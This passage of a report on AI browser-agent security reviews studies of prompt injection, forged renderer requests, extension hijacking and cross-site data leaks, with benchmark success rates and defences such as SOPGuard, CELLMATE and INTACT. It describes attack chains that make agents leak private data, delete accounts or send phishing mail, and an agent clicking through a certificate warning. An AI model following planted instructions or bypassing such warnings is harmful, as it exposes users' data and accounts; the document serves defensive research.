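Google's defence is the most ambitious. Chrome limits its agent to origins related to the user's task and hides frames from unrelated origins. Google had described this design in December 2025, but in the audit Gemini still read the frame from another origin. Chrome may have counted the frame as related because it was also about Alice. Roesner and Kohlbrenner note that it is unclear how Chrome judges relevance, or whether a malicious page could influence that judgement.

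Even a perfect version of this check would miss a lot, because websites commonly include other companies' scripts, and browsers treat whatever those scripts write into the main page as the site's own content. Iqbal examined 1,270 real web pages and found that browsers attribute 58.7% of third-party elements to the site itself, all of which would pass Chrome's check. Browsers have worked this way for decades, on the reasoning that a site's operator has chosen to trust the scripts it includes. But a legitimate script may pass on an advertiser's text, and plain text couldn't do anything on its own until agents arrived.

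The claim is too weak in another respect, because data can cross between sites without any injection. Memory poisoning is one example, and Wang and colleagues built the SOPBench benchmark to measure agents' violations of the policy. *AgentTell* (2026) studies a subtler leak, in which an agent's actions on one website reveal something private it learned on another. For instance, an agent that has read a message from the user's doctor might filter a supermarket's site for food suitable for diabetics. The supermarket can then guess the diagnosis, even though nobody has planted any text and the agent has typed nothing private. *AgentTell* looks at cases in which the user has forbidden the disclosure and the agent could finish the task without it. A model that resisted every injection could still make this mistake, so better injection defences alone would not restore the separation between sites.

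The audit's results are also becoming outdated. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* confirms that Atlas, the only product on which the researchers demonstrated data theft, no longer receives updates. Its successors handle logins differently, so the Atlas results may not apply to them. The lab's list of projects, which already includes a paper due in May 2027, doesn't include a repeat of the audit. The table shows how the browsers behaved in early 2026, and a user who wants to know what Comet or Claude in Chrome does today would need new tests.

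### The sandbox

The same-origin policy restricts what sites can read from each other. The sandbox limits the damage in a worse case, when an attacker exploits a bug in the browser's own code to run programs on the user's computer.

Modern browsers limit the damage from an attack by splitting themselves into processes that the operating system keeps apart. Each site gets its own renderer process, which draws the site's pages and runs their scripts in a sandbox with few privileges. This arrangement, known as site isolation, confines an attacker who takes over a renderer through a bug to one site. To reach other sites or the user's files, the attacker normally needs a second bug to escape the sandbox, and such bugs are hard to find.

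A browsing agent has to work across sites, so some part of it must run outside this confinement. *Site Isolation is Dead* (Lee, Keum et al., 2026) examined two open-source agentic browsers, BrowserOS and Vibe, and seven Chrome extensions. All nine had a similar design. Privileged processes receive the user's request, contact the language model and direct the agent's actions, while ordinary renderers display the web pages. In the extensions, a small script inside each renderer exchanges messages with the privileged processes, for example to pass on the text of a page.

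This separation is sensible, since a hijacked page can't tamper directly with the process that handles the user's requests. But the privileged side accepted requests without checking that they came from the panel where the user types. An attacker who had taken over one page's renderer could therefore send a request that the agent would treat as the user's. The attacker didn't need to manipulate the model, because the request arrived through the user's channel.

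Lee and colleagues also found that the products stored private data where a hijacked page could access it. The data included chat histories and API keys, the credentials a program uses to connect to a language model service.

The forged requests worked on eight of the nine products, letting the attacker read content from other sites. In Nanobrowser, Eko and BrowserOS, the attacker could also click buttons and enter text. The requests failed on WebPilot mainly because it only reads and summarises pages. The second weakness affected all nine products and exposed an API key in seven. One of the seven, HARPA AI, kept its data in storage that web pages can't read directly, but it also had a message channel that fetched the data for them.

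The researchers demonstrated the consequences using test accounts and a test copy of a conference website. In one trial, the attacker obtained the abstract of a paper the user had submitted. In another, the agent sent a phishing email from the user's Gmail account, with wording based on the user's earlier chats.

These attacks require the attacker to take over a renderer first. Lee and colleagues did this with known bugs in an old version of Chromium, the open-source browser on which Chrome and most agentic browsers are based. They did not attack an up-to-date engine, but by their count, Chrome had on average at least one disclosed vulnerability every two months from 2023 to 2025 that let an attacker run code in a renderer. Site isolation limits the damage from such a bug in an ordinary browser, but in these products, the same bug and a missing check on messages gave the attacker access to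 the user's other sites without a sandbox escape.

Vendors can add the missing check with a few lines of code. The browser's main process labels each message with its true origin, and a hijacked renderer can't change that label, so the product can reject requests that don't come from the user's panel. Vendors can also move private data to storage that only the privileged side can read. BrowserOS fixed the reported flaws, and the other vendors had not replied when the paper was written.

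The fix had removed one link from the chain, but BrowserOS later redesigned this part of its software to handle prompts in a small server program on the user's computer. Lee and colleagues found that a similar attack worked on the new design with a shorter chain. It no longer required a browser bug, because an attacker's web page could send the forged request by itself.

The paper also compares forged requests with indirect prompt injection. When the planted text contained a single instruction, to open a web address, the injection succeeded 89% of the time against BrowserOS and 52% of the time against Nanobrowser. Injections that required several actions in a row failed. Forged requests could carry out long sequences because the agent treated them like any task from its user. The researchers then tried a safeguard that keeps page text away from the part of the agent that makes plans and has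 a second model check each action. It stopped every injection in 100 tasks per product. With the safeguard, BrowserOS completed 14% of ordinary tasks, down from 20%, and Nanobrowser completed 29%, up from 27%. The researchers had adapted their injections to get around the products' existing protections, but not the new safeguard.

Lee and colleagues chose open-source browsers because closed ones are much harder to analyse, so their results don't show whether Comet or Chrome has the same flaw. Their sample did include a widely used product, the Sider extension, which had six million users.

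In September 2026, researchers demonstrated BragJack, an attack in which a malicious browser extension takes control of the browser's AI assistant. *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) lists Chrome, Edge, Comet, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome as affected. Some of the demonstrations could access files, sensors and browser data, according to The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026). The attack is harder to spread than one delivered by a web page because the user has to install the extension first.

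### Outdated engines and missing warnings

An attacker who needs a renderer bug can easily find one if the browser is out of date. When Chromium's developers fix a vulnerability, attackers can study the fix to locate the bug, and every browser that has not yet adopted the fix remains exposed. Many agentic browsers are weeks or months behind on such fixes, according to Trail of Bits, so an attacker could plant text that steers the agent to a page that exploits an old bug.

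Trail of Bits gave no version numbers, and the best available check offers only limited support. Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents*, recorded the browser versions of eight agents, including Comet, ChatGPT Agent and Claude for Chrome. Only one, Browserbase's Director, was significantly out of date. On 19 September 2025 it used Chromium 124, which was 16 major versions behind and had 340 publicly reported vulnerabilities by November. Browserbase had updated it by 13 November.

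The two findings are compatible, since Trail of Bits may have tested other products, or the same ones at other times. Version numbers are also an imperfect measure of whether a browser is patched. *Chromium Drift*, a website that tracks how far each major browser is behind Chrome, notes that some browsers stay on an older version and add newer security fixes to it. A browser one version behind may be fully patched, though this is unlikely for one 16 versions behind. Extensions such as Claude in Chrome avoid this lag as long as the user keeps Chrome up to date.

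Ukani and colleagues ran 15 tests and counted 30 privacy problems, at least two in each product. In seven of the 30, the agent just sends data to a model on someone else's servers, which most users would expect. Some boundaries held in every product. None of the agents loaded an insecure version of a page when a secure one was available, and all of them blocked insecure scripts on secure pages.

Warnings about dangerous sites were much less reliable. Chrome displays a full-page warning before it opens a site on Google's list of known phishing and malware pages. When Ukani and colleagues sent eight agents to a test page on that list, six of them, including Comet and ChatGPT Agent, gave no such warning. Claude for Chrome and Claude Computer Use showed the warning built into the browsers they ran in. A user who would have heeded the warning may never see it, and may assume the agent has checked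 the site.

Even when a warning appears, the agent may ignore it. In another test, a page had a self-signed security certificate, meaning no recognised authority had vouched for the site's identity. The browser controlled by Browser Use displayed its usual warning, and the model clicked through it to finish the task.

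## Benchmarks: how often attacks succeed

In their audit, Roesner and Kohlbrenner recorded a yes if an agent crossed a boundary even once, which shows that a leak is possible but not how often one happens. To measure frequency, researchers use benchmarks, running the same kind of attack many times under fixed conditions. They report the attack success rate, the share of runs in which the agent does what the attacker wanted.

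### SOPBench: data carried from one site to another

Wang and colleagues published SOPBench in June 2026 to measure how often agents carry private data across origins. They built ten kinds of page that hold private data: a shop, a bank, an airline, an email inbox, a calendar, a messaging service, a recruitment portal, a document store, a health insurer and a pharmacy. They paired each with five kinds of page where the data could leak, modelled on X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms, which made 50 pairs.

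In each run, the user gives the agent two ordinary tasks. For example, the agent might check a prescription on the pharmacy's site and then reply to a comment on Reddit. The attacker has planted text on the Reddit page that asks for the prescription details, which are still in the agent's history. On Reddit the attacker can only post like any other user, but an attacker who owns a Google Form controls everything on it.

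The researchers counted a run as a leak only if the agent wrote the exact data the attacker had asked for. They did not count runs in which the agent revealed half an address or paraphrased a prescription. The rates therefore underestimate how often agents leak private data.

The tests covered five browsers and six models. Three of the browsers, BrowserOS and the older research agents VisualWebArena and SeeAct, are open source. The researchers ran each of these 100 times with each of three OpenAI models (GPT-5.4-mini, o3 and GPT-5.4). They had to operate the other two, Comet and Atlas, by hand, so they ran each pairing of browser and model only three times. Comet used GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Atlas used GPT-5.5.

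Attack success rates varied widely, even within one product. With handwritten attack text, BrowserOS running GPT-5.4 leaked data from the recruitment portal to Reddit in 3% of runs, but it leaked data to Google Forms in 100% of runs for nine of the ten kinds of private page. Leaks to forms were likely more common because the attacker controls the whole page and because a request for data looks normal on a form. The benchmark can't separate these two effects.

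The software around the model also made a large difference. With GPT-5.4 and the pharmacy and Reddit pair, SeeAct leaked in 95% of runs, VisualWebArena in 59% and BrowserOS in 5%. A success rate measured in one browser is therefore a poor guide to the same model's rate in another. Wang and colleagues suggest that newer browsers have stronger safeguards, and BrowserOS does include instructions that warn the model about prompt injection.

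Much of BrowserOS's apparent safety in the first round came from weak attack text. In a second round, one model wrote variants of the text, another scored them, and the best were revised further. With these stronger attacks, the leak rate from the recruitment portal to Reddit rose from 3% to 49%. The average rate for Reddit across all ten kinds of private page rose from 20% to more than 50%.

Comet and Atlas were tested only with the handwritten text. Across all 50 pairs, Atlas leaked in 99 of 150 runs, while Comet leaked in 92 of 150 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 100 of 150 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Only these totals are informative, because each pair was run just three times. For example, Atlas did not leak airline details to GitHub in any of its three runs, but this could be chance. If its true leak rate were 66% for every pair, about two of the 50 pairs would show no leaks (0.34³ × 50 ≈ 2), and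 two did.

Most of the pages were synthetic. GPT-5.4 generated them to resemble real sites, so that no real person's data was at risk. Using synthetic pages probably didn't inflate the results much. When Wang and colleagues tested BrowserOS with GPT-5.4 on a small set of saved copies of real pages, the rates ranged from 40% to 98%, well within the range for the synthetic pages.

A more generous assumption is that the attacker knows what data the agent has just handled, since the planted text asked for exactly that data. Someone who posts a comment on Reddit doesn't know whether the next reader's agent has come from a pharmacy or an airline, so a real attacker would have to guess or ask more vaguely. The success rates therefore apply better to an attacker who knows the victim's habits than to one who plants text for any agent that happens to read it.

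### Leaks without an attacker

Wang and colleagues also measured a leak that needs no attacker. The agent summarises a page that has a private page framed inside it, then writes the summary into a text box on the outer page. In BrowserOS, the private data reached the outer site every time, with all three models and all nine pairs they tried.

When the agent visited the two pages in turn, again without planted text, no data passed between them. This result rules out confusion between tasks as the cause of the leaks in the main benchmark. The agents leaked data because they followed instructions in the attacker's text.

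The 100% figure comes from runs in which the user asked for a summary of everything on the page and the agent wrote one. It applies only to private pages that other sites can embed, and many can't be embedded. Where such a page does load, these runs suggest that nothing in BrowserOS stops its contents from reaching the outer site. The researchers then built SOPGuard, a defence that tracks which origin each piece of data came from.

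### Starting an attacker's task and finishing it

In SOPBench, the attacker only needs the agent to write text into a box. Other harms take a series of actions. To delete a code project, for example, an agent has to find the settings page, choose the right control and confirm. It may start the attacker's task and never complete it.

WASP, a 2025 benchmark for web agents, drew attention to the gap between partial and complete success. Its attackers post manually written instructions on test versions of Reddit and the code-hosting site GitLab. Chen and colleagues report that attacks partially succeeded in most trials, even against leading models. But *MUZZLE* (Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the attacks usually got no further.

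MUZZLE is a program that searches for attacks automatically. It records how an agent carries out an ordinary task, plants text where the agent will read it, and revises the attack after each failure. The attacker needs a private copy of the agent to study beforehand, but can carry out the attack with only an ordinary user's ability to post. The tests took place on a closed network with a code-hosting site, a forum, a marketplace and a database administration page.

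Syros and colleagues tested 11 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal, running the search five times for each against the Browser Use framework with GPT-4o. The agent took up the attacker's goal in 43 of the 55 runs (78%) but completed it in 18 (33%).

Some goals were much harder to complete than others. In four of five runs, the agent tried to add a webhook, a setting that would send a project's activity to the attacker, but it never finished. Syros and colleagues attribute this to the long form it had to fill in. The agent also tried to give away the user's password in four of five runs, and in all four it entered the password on a fake login page.

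The researchers then changed the model on the forum and the agent on the code-hosting site. Each row below covers 15 runs with three different goals.

| Site | Agent and model | Took up the goal | Completed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum | Browser Use, GPT-4o | 12 | 7 |
| Forum | Browser Use, GPT-4.1 | 10 | 10 |
| Forum | Browser Use, Qwen3-VL-32B | 9 | 9 |
| Code hosting | Browser Use, GPT-4o | 11 | 3 |
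| Code hosting | Agent-E, GPT-4o | 9 | 7 |

On the forum, GPT-4o began pursuing the attacker's goal most often of the three models but completed it least often. It frequently returned to the user's task partway through, especially when the next action was irreversible, whereas GPT-4.1 and Qwen completed every attack they began. GPT-4o would therefore rank worst on a benchmark that measured only the first step and best on one that measured completed harm. The numbers are small, so the ranking could change with more runs.

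Agent-E, another open-source agent, divides the work between a planner and a component that operates the browser. The only feedback the planner gets is whether each step succeeded, so it cannot detect when planted text has diverted the browser component to another task.

Two of the attacker's goals required the agent to move to a different site. In one, injected text on the marketplace was meant to make the agent open the database page and delete a table, which it did in two of five runs. In the other, injected text on the code-hosting site was meant to make the agent sign in to the forum with stored credentials and delete the user's account, which it did in one of five runs. The user's task had nothing to do with the forum. The agent's owner had already supplied the credentials, so the attacker needed only the injection and an agent that would cross from one site to the other.

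Lee and colleagues found that injections requiring several actions in a row failed against BrowserOS and Nanobrowser. MUZZLE's results come from different products, so they don't contradict that finding, but they make it less reassuring because they show that a search that learns from its failures can find multi-step attacks. One successful search took only about 15 minutes.

Syros and colleagues also compared MUZZLE's attack text with WASP's fixed template, using ten runs on each of three sites. MUZZLE's text succeeded in 87% of runs and the template in 20%. The 87% overstates how often MUZZLE succeeds on a new goal, because the researchers chose goals that it had already achieved. The 33% from the main experiment is a better guide. The 44 attacks that the paper counts are successful runs, many of them with the same goal.

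GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are old models, and neither agent had a dedicated defence against injection. Current models act on planted instructions less often, but they are also far better at long tasks, so one that does pursue an attacker's goal is less likely to fail at completing a long form.

The makers of Browser Use and Agent-E had not replied to the researchers' reports by mid-June 2026. The researchers did not report the attacks to OpenAI, because they regard injection as a known class of threat rather than a software vulnerability that warrants a CVE.

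### A chain with one measured link

Yang, Na and Choi (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection*, examined a complete theft of private data from ChatGPT. They studied a chatbot with a web tool, which is simpler than a browsing agent. The user asks the chatbot to summarise a page, and the attacker controls only that page. The private data is in the chatbot's memory of the user.

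The exploit chain has three steps. Hidden text on the page diverts the chatbot from writing the summary. Text on a second page then overcomes the model's tendency to withhold personal data. Finally, the chatbot requests a web address that contains the data, and the attacker reads the data in the server's log.

Yang and colleagues measured only the diversion. Their new technique worked in 121 of 168 attempts (72%) against a chatbot running ChatGPT 5.3, while an older technique worked in 4 of 136 (3%). Testing with only the older technique would have made the chatbot look fairly safe.

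The researchers demonstrated the whole chain on ChatGPT 5.2, using an invented birthday. The server's log shows three requests within five seconds, the last of which contains the birthday. This shows that the chain can work, but the paper gives no success rate for it. The 72% figure is not a substitute, because it covers only one of the three links and comes from a different version of the model.

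Even the 72% was measured under conditions that favoured the attacker. The attacker had to predict what the user would ask, and every test used the same request. All the prompts were in Korean, and the researchers noticed that small changes in tone affected the results. They expect that a more reliable way to get past the model's refusals would substantially raise the whole chain's success rate.

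### The rates vendors publish

Vendors report much lower figures for their recent models. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios in Anthropic's browser tests of Claude Opus 5. It also reports that attackers had a success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts in a test by the security firm Gray Swan that was not limited to browsers, compared with 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8.

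No successes in 129 scenarios is a strong result, but the true rate could still be above zero. If 2% of such scenarios were vulnerable, a random sample of 129 would have about a 7% chance of containing none of them (0.98¹²⁹ ≈ 0.07).

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, from September, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test, but that it is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed in November. Their system card again covers prompt injection in agents, according to the outline in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

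According to OpenAI figures from August 2026, reported in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, direct attacks against the Sol version of GPT-5.6 succeeded about 0.05% of the time. OpenAI generated these attacks with GPT-Red, a model it had trained to attack other models. Direct attacks come from the user, so this figure has little bearing on the risk from web pages written by strangers.

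Indirect attacks succeeded in 3.77% of attempts against Sol. The rates for the other two versions, Terra and Luna, were 3.32% and 2.94%. These figures are averages over all of OpenAI's test environments, so they don't isolate the risk from web pages.

In SOPBench, a test from outside Google, Comet had 100 leaks in 150 runs when it used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The result reflects Comet as much as Gemini, and Google's own browser has different safeguards.

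### Why the rates can't be ranked

It is tempting to put all these numbers in order and pick the safest product. The table shows how little they have in common.

| Test | Rate | What the attacker can do | Attempts behind each result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOPBench (Wang and colleagues), BrowserOS with GPT-5.4 | 3% to 100% | Post on a page or own it; ask for data the agent has just handled | One handwritten text |
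| MUZZLE (Syros and colleagues), Browser Use with GPT-4o | 33% | Study a copy of the agent, then post as an ordinary user | A whole search, with revisions |
| ChatGPT 5.3 (Yang and colleagues) | 72% | Control the page and predict the user's request | One |
| Gray Swan's test of Opus 5 (The Decoder) | 2.0% | Plant instructions in content the model reads | 15 |
| OpenAI's indirect tests of GPT-5.6 Sol (TechRepublic) | 3.77% | Plant text in pages, emails, files or tool results | One |

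Repeating an attack can make it much more likely to succeed. SuperAlign, a website that summarises Anthropic's tests, gives figures for the older Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its graphical interface. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate rose to 78.6% after 200 attempts. With safeguards on, the rate after 200 attempts was 57.1%. The same model's rate on constrained coding tasks was 0% after 200 attempts, so a single figure for Opus 4.6 would be misleading.

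The success rate per attempt can't be reliably converted into the chance of at least one success over many attempts, or the reverse, because attempts may not be independent. The attacker reached 79% on Opus 4.6 after 200 attempts, but would have needed only eight if each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success. Attacks evidently succeeded quickly in some scenarios but not in others. Similarly, OpenAI's 3.77% per attempt would give a 44% chance of at least one success in 15 attempts only if the attempts were independent. Comparing that 44% with Gray Swan's 2.0% for Opus 5 would be wrong for this reason and because the two tests used different attacks.

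Differences in attack quality are the hardest to correct for, because the reported result doesn't show how strong the attacks were. Yang and colleagues got 3% or 72% from the same model depending on the technique. A vendor that tests its own model with a well-trained adversary will publish a worse number than one that reuses old attacks, even if its product is safer. OpenAI's 3.77% may partly reflect this kind of stronger testing.

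A single model can have several attack success rates, all of them correct. For Opus 5, the rate was 0% in 129 browser scenarios and 2.0% in Gray Swan's test, and Anthropic reported 3.8% for attacks by professional red-teamers with Anthropic's further safeguards off. The rate for browser attacks with the product's safeguards on is most relevant to a user of Claude in Chrome, while a developer who builds an agent on the bare model needs the rate without them.

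Comparisons within a single test are much safer. The fall from 5.5% to 2.0% between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 is good evidence of progress because both models faced the same benchmark with the same number of attempts. The difference between SeeAct and BrowserOS also comes from a single test, SOPBench.

### From one step to a whole chain

On the same set of attacks, a chain that begins with an injection can succeed no more often than the injection itself. Its success rate also depends on what the agent does after it accepts the planted text, which varied widely in the MUZZLE runs. GPT-4.1 completed all ten of the attacks it began on the forum, while GPT-4o in Browser Use completed three of eleven on the code-hosting site.

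The definition of success also has to match. If a vendor counts an attack only when the model completes the attacker's task, the published rate already covers several steps of the chain, and the model may have accepted planted text more often than that. Multiplying the rate by the chance of the later steps would count them twice. If the vendor instead counts any sign that the model followed the planted text, the rate of completed harm will be lower than the published rate.

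SOPBench has the same complication because the user's own request puts the private data in the agent's history before the attack starts. Its rates therefore cover the injection and the leak but not fetching the data. If the user has just been to the pharmacy's site, that step has already happened, and the SOPBench rate is close to the rate for the whole chain. Otherwise, the planted text must also get the agent to open the pharmacy's site and find the prescription, and SOPBench doesn't measure how often that succeeds.

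An average success rate can also hide the route an attacker would choose. In SOPBench, an attacker who failed against BrowserOS on Reddit could have switched to a Google Form.

Some chains, such as the forged requests that Lee and colleagues sent to BrowserOS, don't depend on the injection rate. Measuring how often such a chain succeeds requires running the whole chain against the product many times.

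## Tests of defences that break a chain

A defence can break an exploit chain at any link. It can stop the agent from following planted text, keep it away from private data, block the request that would send data out, or hold an action until the user approves it.

A defence must also let the agent do harmless tasks, because a browser that refused every request would be safe but useless. One good check is to have the agent copy a flight's departure time from a user's email into a calendar. This moves private data from one site to another, as a theft would, but at the user's request.

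### Stopping the injection

Developers try to remove the first link by training the model to ignore planted instructions, warning it in its prompt, or adding a detector that looks for injections in each page. Google does all three in Chrome, as Parker (2025) describes in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*. It trains the model on known attacks, prompts it to put the user's instructions above the page's, and runs a classifier on every page the agent sees. All these measures depend on a model's judgement of text.

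Wang and colleagues tested five detectors on the kinds of site where data leaks in SOPBench. For each kind, they used 100 pages with planted text and 100 clean pages from the real web. No detector did well on both. WARD missed at most 2% of the planted pages, but it flagged 26% to 47% of the clean ones, so often that most people would probably turn it off. BrowseSafe missed 41% to 64% of the planted pages and flagged 7% to 39% of the clean ones.

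Many defences of this kind have failed against attacks adapted to them. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that revised its text over hundreds of rounds and made more than 20,000 attacks on nine defence set-ups. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with their default safety settings on, all leaked every secret they held.

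The only defence that didn't fail was a filter written in ordinary code, which checked each answer before releasing it and leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Such a filter would be harder to apply to a browser, because code can search an answer for a known password but can't identify in advance which sentences in a mailbox are private.

Newer models do much better, at least against attacks that don't adapt to them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 scenarios, some of them in a browser, ten times each. Without further safeguards, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average, compared with 19.03% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. With each company's automatic reviewer on, the rates were zero and 5.83%. The attacks were optimised against an older model, Claude Opus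 4.7, so the test doesn't show how well the newer models would resist attacks optimised against them.

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026) uses a group of AI agents as the attacker. The agents share notes as they search for text that works, and the resulting attacks still worked on frontier models. More capable models were also better at cooperating in this way, so progress in AI may help attackers as well as defenders.

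Training is still worthwhile, because a model that ignores 99.9% of mass-produced attacks removes most of the risk from people who plant the same text everywhere and never revise it. But it may not stop a determined attacker. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) offers some early support for defences outside the model. Against one such defence, attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time before the attacker adapted and 2.6% afterwards. The sample was tiny (n = 3), so the fall means little, but the rate did not rise sharply.

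### Limiting what the agent can reach

Trail of Bits recommends a separate browser, which keeps the agent out of the user's accounts until the user signs in there. Other defences leave the agent in the user's own browser but limit its access to what the task needs.

Chrome's Agent Origin Sets limit which origins its agent can use. A gating function checks whether each new site is relevant to the task, and the full design sorts the approved origins into two sets. The agent can only read from origins in the read-only set, but it can also click and type on those in the read-writable set. The gating function doesn't see web content, so planted text can't influence it directly.

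According to Parker, the version Google first released tracked only the read-writable set, so the agent could write to any site it was allowed to read. If a task involved both the user's mail and a stranger's form, the agent could copy the mail into the form.

Parker gives no test results, so the best outside check is still the audit by Roesner and Kohlbrenner. The drawback for users is that the agent may refuse a site that it turns out to need for the task. Google expected to adjust the gating function to reduce "unnecessary friction".

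Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *CELLMATE*, propose finer limits, on what the agent may do within each site. Their browser extension checks HTTP requests, the messages that a browser sends to a website's server. They chose this level because a request to delete a project looks the same to the server however the agent triggers it. Clicks are harder to regulate, since a click at one spot on the screen might open an email or delete it, depending on the page. An agent can also get around a ban on a particular action. When the researchers stopped an agent from opening a site by its address, it found the site through a search engine and clicked the result.

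CELLMATE needs each website to publish an agent sitemap, a list that matches requests to named actions such as "view cart" or "place order". The site's developers, or someone else the user trusts, then write policies for these actions, such as one that allows purchases up to a chosen amount. When the user sets a task, a language model selects the sites and the smallest set of policies that the task requires. The model receives only the user's request and the policies, so a web page can't influence the choice. After the user confirms the selection, the extension rejects any request outside it.

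In the main security test, the researchers assumed that an attacker had already taken over the agent completely, rather than trying to fool a model. They wrote scripts for 12 attacks on GitLab, such as deleting a project or giving the attacker access to it. The user's task required only reading and commenting on issues, which are reports about a project. CELLMATE blocked all 12 attacks.

This is good evidence that the enforcement works, but it doesn't show that 12 out of 12 real attacks would fail, because the researchers chose goals that needed forbidden actions. An agent with permission to comment can still put private data in a comment. Permissions can also allow more than intended. For example, a policy that allows a checkout under $50 would allow two checkouts of $49 unless it also counts them, which CELLMATE can do.

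Selecting the policies is less reliable than enforcing them. Three models chose exactly the right set for at least 94% of tasks in each of three categories: shopping, travel and software projects. Some mistakes gave the agent permissions it didn't need. Others left out a permission, so an agent asked to create a list and rename it could only create it.

CELLMATE's request checks slowed page navigation by 7.25% to 15%, which a user would hardly notice next to the time the model takes. Preparation is a bigger burden. The researchers wrote a GitLab sitemap covering 51 functions by hand, and every other site would need its own. Users also have to be specific, since CELLMATE rejects "purchase a coffee maker" because the user hasn't named a shop.

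### Controlling what leaves

Trail of Bits proposes a rule for outgoing requests that doesn't rely on a model's judgement. The browser keeps a list of the origins whose content has entered the chat, counting each attached file as a separate origin. If the list is empty, the agent may send requests anywhere. If it contains one origin, the agent may send requests only to that origin. If it contains two or more, the agent may send none, because nobody can tell which origin influenced the model's output.

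The rule is easy to check and hard to bypass through persuasion, but it would block much of what people want agents to do. An agent that had opened one shop's site couldn't compare its prices with another's. Trail of Bits would also allow web searches only while the list is empty, because results come from many sites and a search can itself leak data, so a user reading an article couldn't ask the agent to look up its author. Trail of Bits presented the rule as a proposal that needs further research and published no tests of it.

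Wang and colleagues built SOPGuard into BrowserOS. It tries to work out which origins influenced a piece of text instead of assuming that they all did. The flight example shows how it works.

1. Labelling: when the agent reads the airline's email, SOPGuard stores the text in a database with the webmail site's origin as its label.
2. Carrying labels forward: the agent writes "Departs 14:35" in its own words. SOPGuard asks the model which stored items this new text came from, and gives the text their labels. Text drawn from several sites gets all of their labels.
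3. Comparison: when the agent tries to type the time into the calendar, SOPGuard compares the text's labels with the calendar's origin.
4. Confirmation: the origins differ, so SOPGuard pauses the action and shows a pop-up that names both. The agent types the time only if the user clicks "Approve".

The second step is the difficult one. If a browser gave every text the labels of all the sites in the agent's history, the user would get a warning for writing a comment on one site after visiting another. Wang and colleagues compared SOPGuard's labels with labels assigned by people, using a score on which 1 is a perfect match. GPT-5.4 and o3 scored at least 0.955 with up to ten origins. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini did somewhat worse, so the method may not suit cheap models.

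With SOPGuard on, the violation rate in SOPBench fell to 0.00, both for planted text and for the leaks that needed no attacker. Tasks took 2.07% to 5.79% longer, and the researchers found no significant change in how many the agent completed. SOPGuard's extra calls to the model also cost money.

The researchers do not count a transfer as a violation if the user approves it. A user who approved every pop-up would therefore leak as much data as before, and the violation rate would still be zero. The result shows that SOPGuard caught the transfers in the benchmark, but a person's protection also depends on what they click.

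SOPGuard's labels have a weakness because the model that infers them also reads the attacker's text. Wang and colleagues tested this with 100 cases in which the planted text was designed to mislead the labelling as well as steal the data. Handwritten attacks hardly raised the violation rate. Automatically optimised attacks raised it slightly, but needed many more attempts. Wang and colleagues accept that stronger attacks may exist.

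Like any rule based on origins, SOPGuard can't stop a theft within one site, such as the Instagram attack. It also checks only the tools that write text into a page, whereas the chain Yang and colleagues demonstrated on ChatGPT sent the data out inside a web address. Chrome checks that route separately, restricting addresses written by the model to known public ones.

### Stopping the unapproved action

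Chrome also uses a second model, the User Alignment Critic, to check whether each action serves the user's goal before the agent carries it out. The critic receives a description of the action but no unfiltered web content, so a page can't plant instructions in it directly. The user must approve before the agent opens certain sensitive sites, such as banks, or signs in with a saved password. The agent is also supposed to pause before making purchases or sending messages. Some of these checks are fixed rules, while others depend on a model identifying an action as important.

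Iqbal published a more radical approach, INTACT, in October 2026. It builds on what he calls web semantics, the browser's existing rules about what each part of a page can do. For example, a link can open an address, but a paragraph can't, whatever text it contains. INTACT adds a record of which company's script created or changed each page element.

When the model chooses an action, INTACT shows it one page element at a time instead of the whole page, along with the user's request and a bare log of earlier steps. The model decides whether the task requires a click, typing or a selection on that element. A planted note can therefore affect only the decision about the note itself. The harness then rejects steps that the element doesn't support, such as a click on plain text, and prompts the user before acting on anything from a third party.

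Iqbal tested INTACT on 1,091 real web pages, with one attack inserted into each. He instructed the model to obey planted text, so the test measured what an agent could still do after an attack had succeeded in misleading it. A conventional planner that read the whole page followed the attack on 73.1% of pages. With INTACT, 12.8% of attacks got through the planner, and each of those could at most produce a request for the user's consent. In 546 of the attacks, the planted text was a request for data from elsewhere on the page. The conventional planner copied that data 345 times, and INTACT's planner never did.

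These are strong results for attacks from advertisements and embedded services. However, INTACT trusts whatever the site's own server delivers, which would normally include an email in a webmail page or a stranger's comment on a forum. Showing elements separately would still stop a comment from directing clicks elsewhere on the page, but a click on a link inside the comment would not trigger a request for consent.

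The main drawback for the user is delay. Planning a task took a median of 83 seconds, compared with 2.5 seconds for the conventional planner. Iqbal estimates that running the model's calls in parallel would cut this to about 12.5 seconds, though he hasn't built that version. Each task also cost about a quarter of a cent more.

INTACT also produces unsuitable plans for some tasks. A model acting as judge found that only the conventional plan was suitable for 40 tasks (3.7%). It rated 10% of INTACT's plans unsuitable, compared with 4.9% of the conventional ones, so the 3.7% figure makes INTACT look better than the 10% figure does. None of these figures comes from carrying out the plans.

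### Approval fatigue

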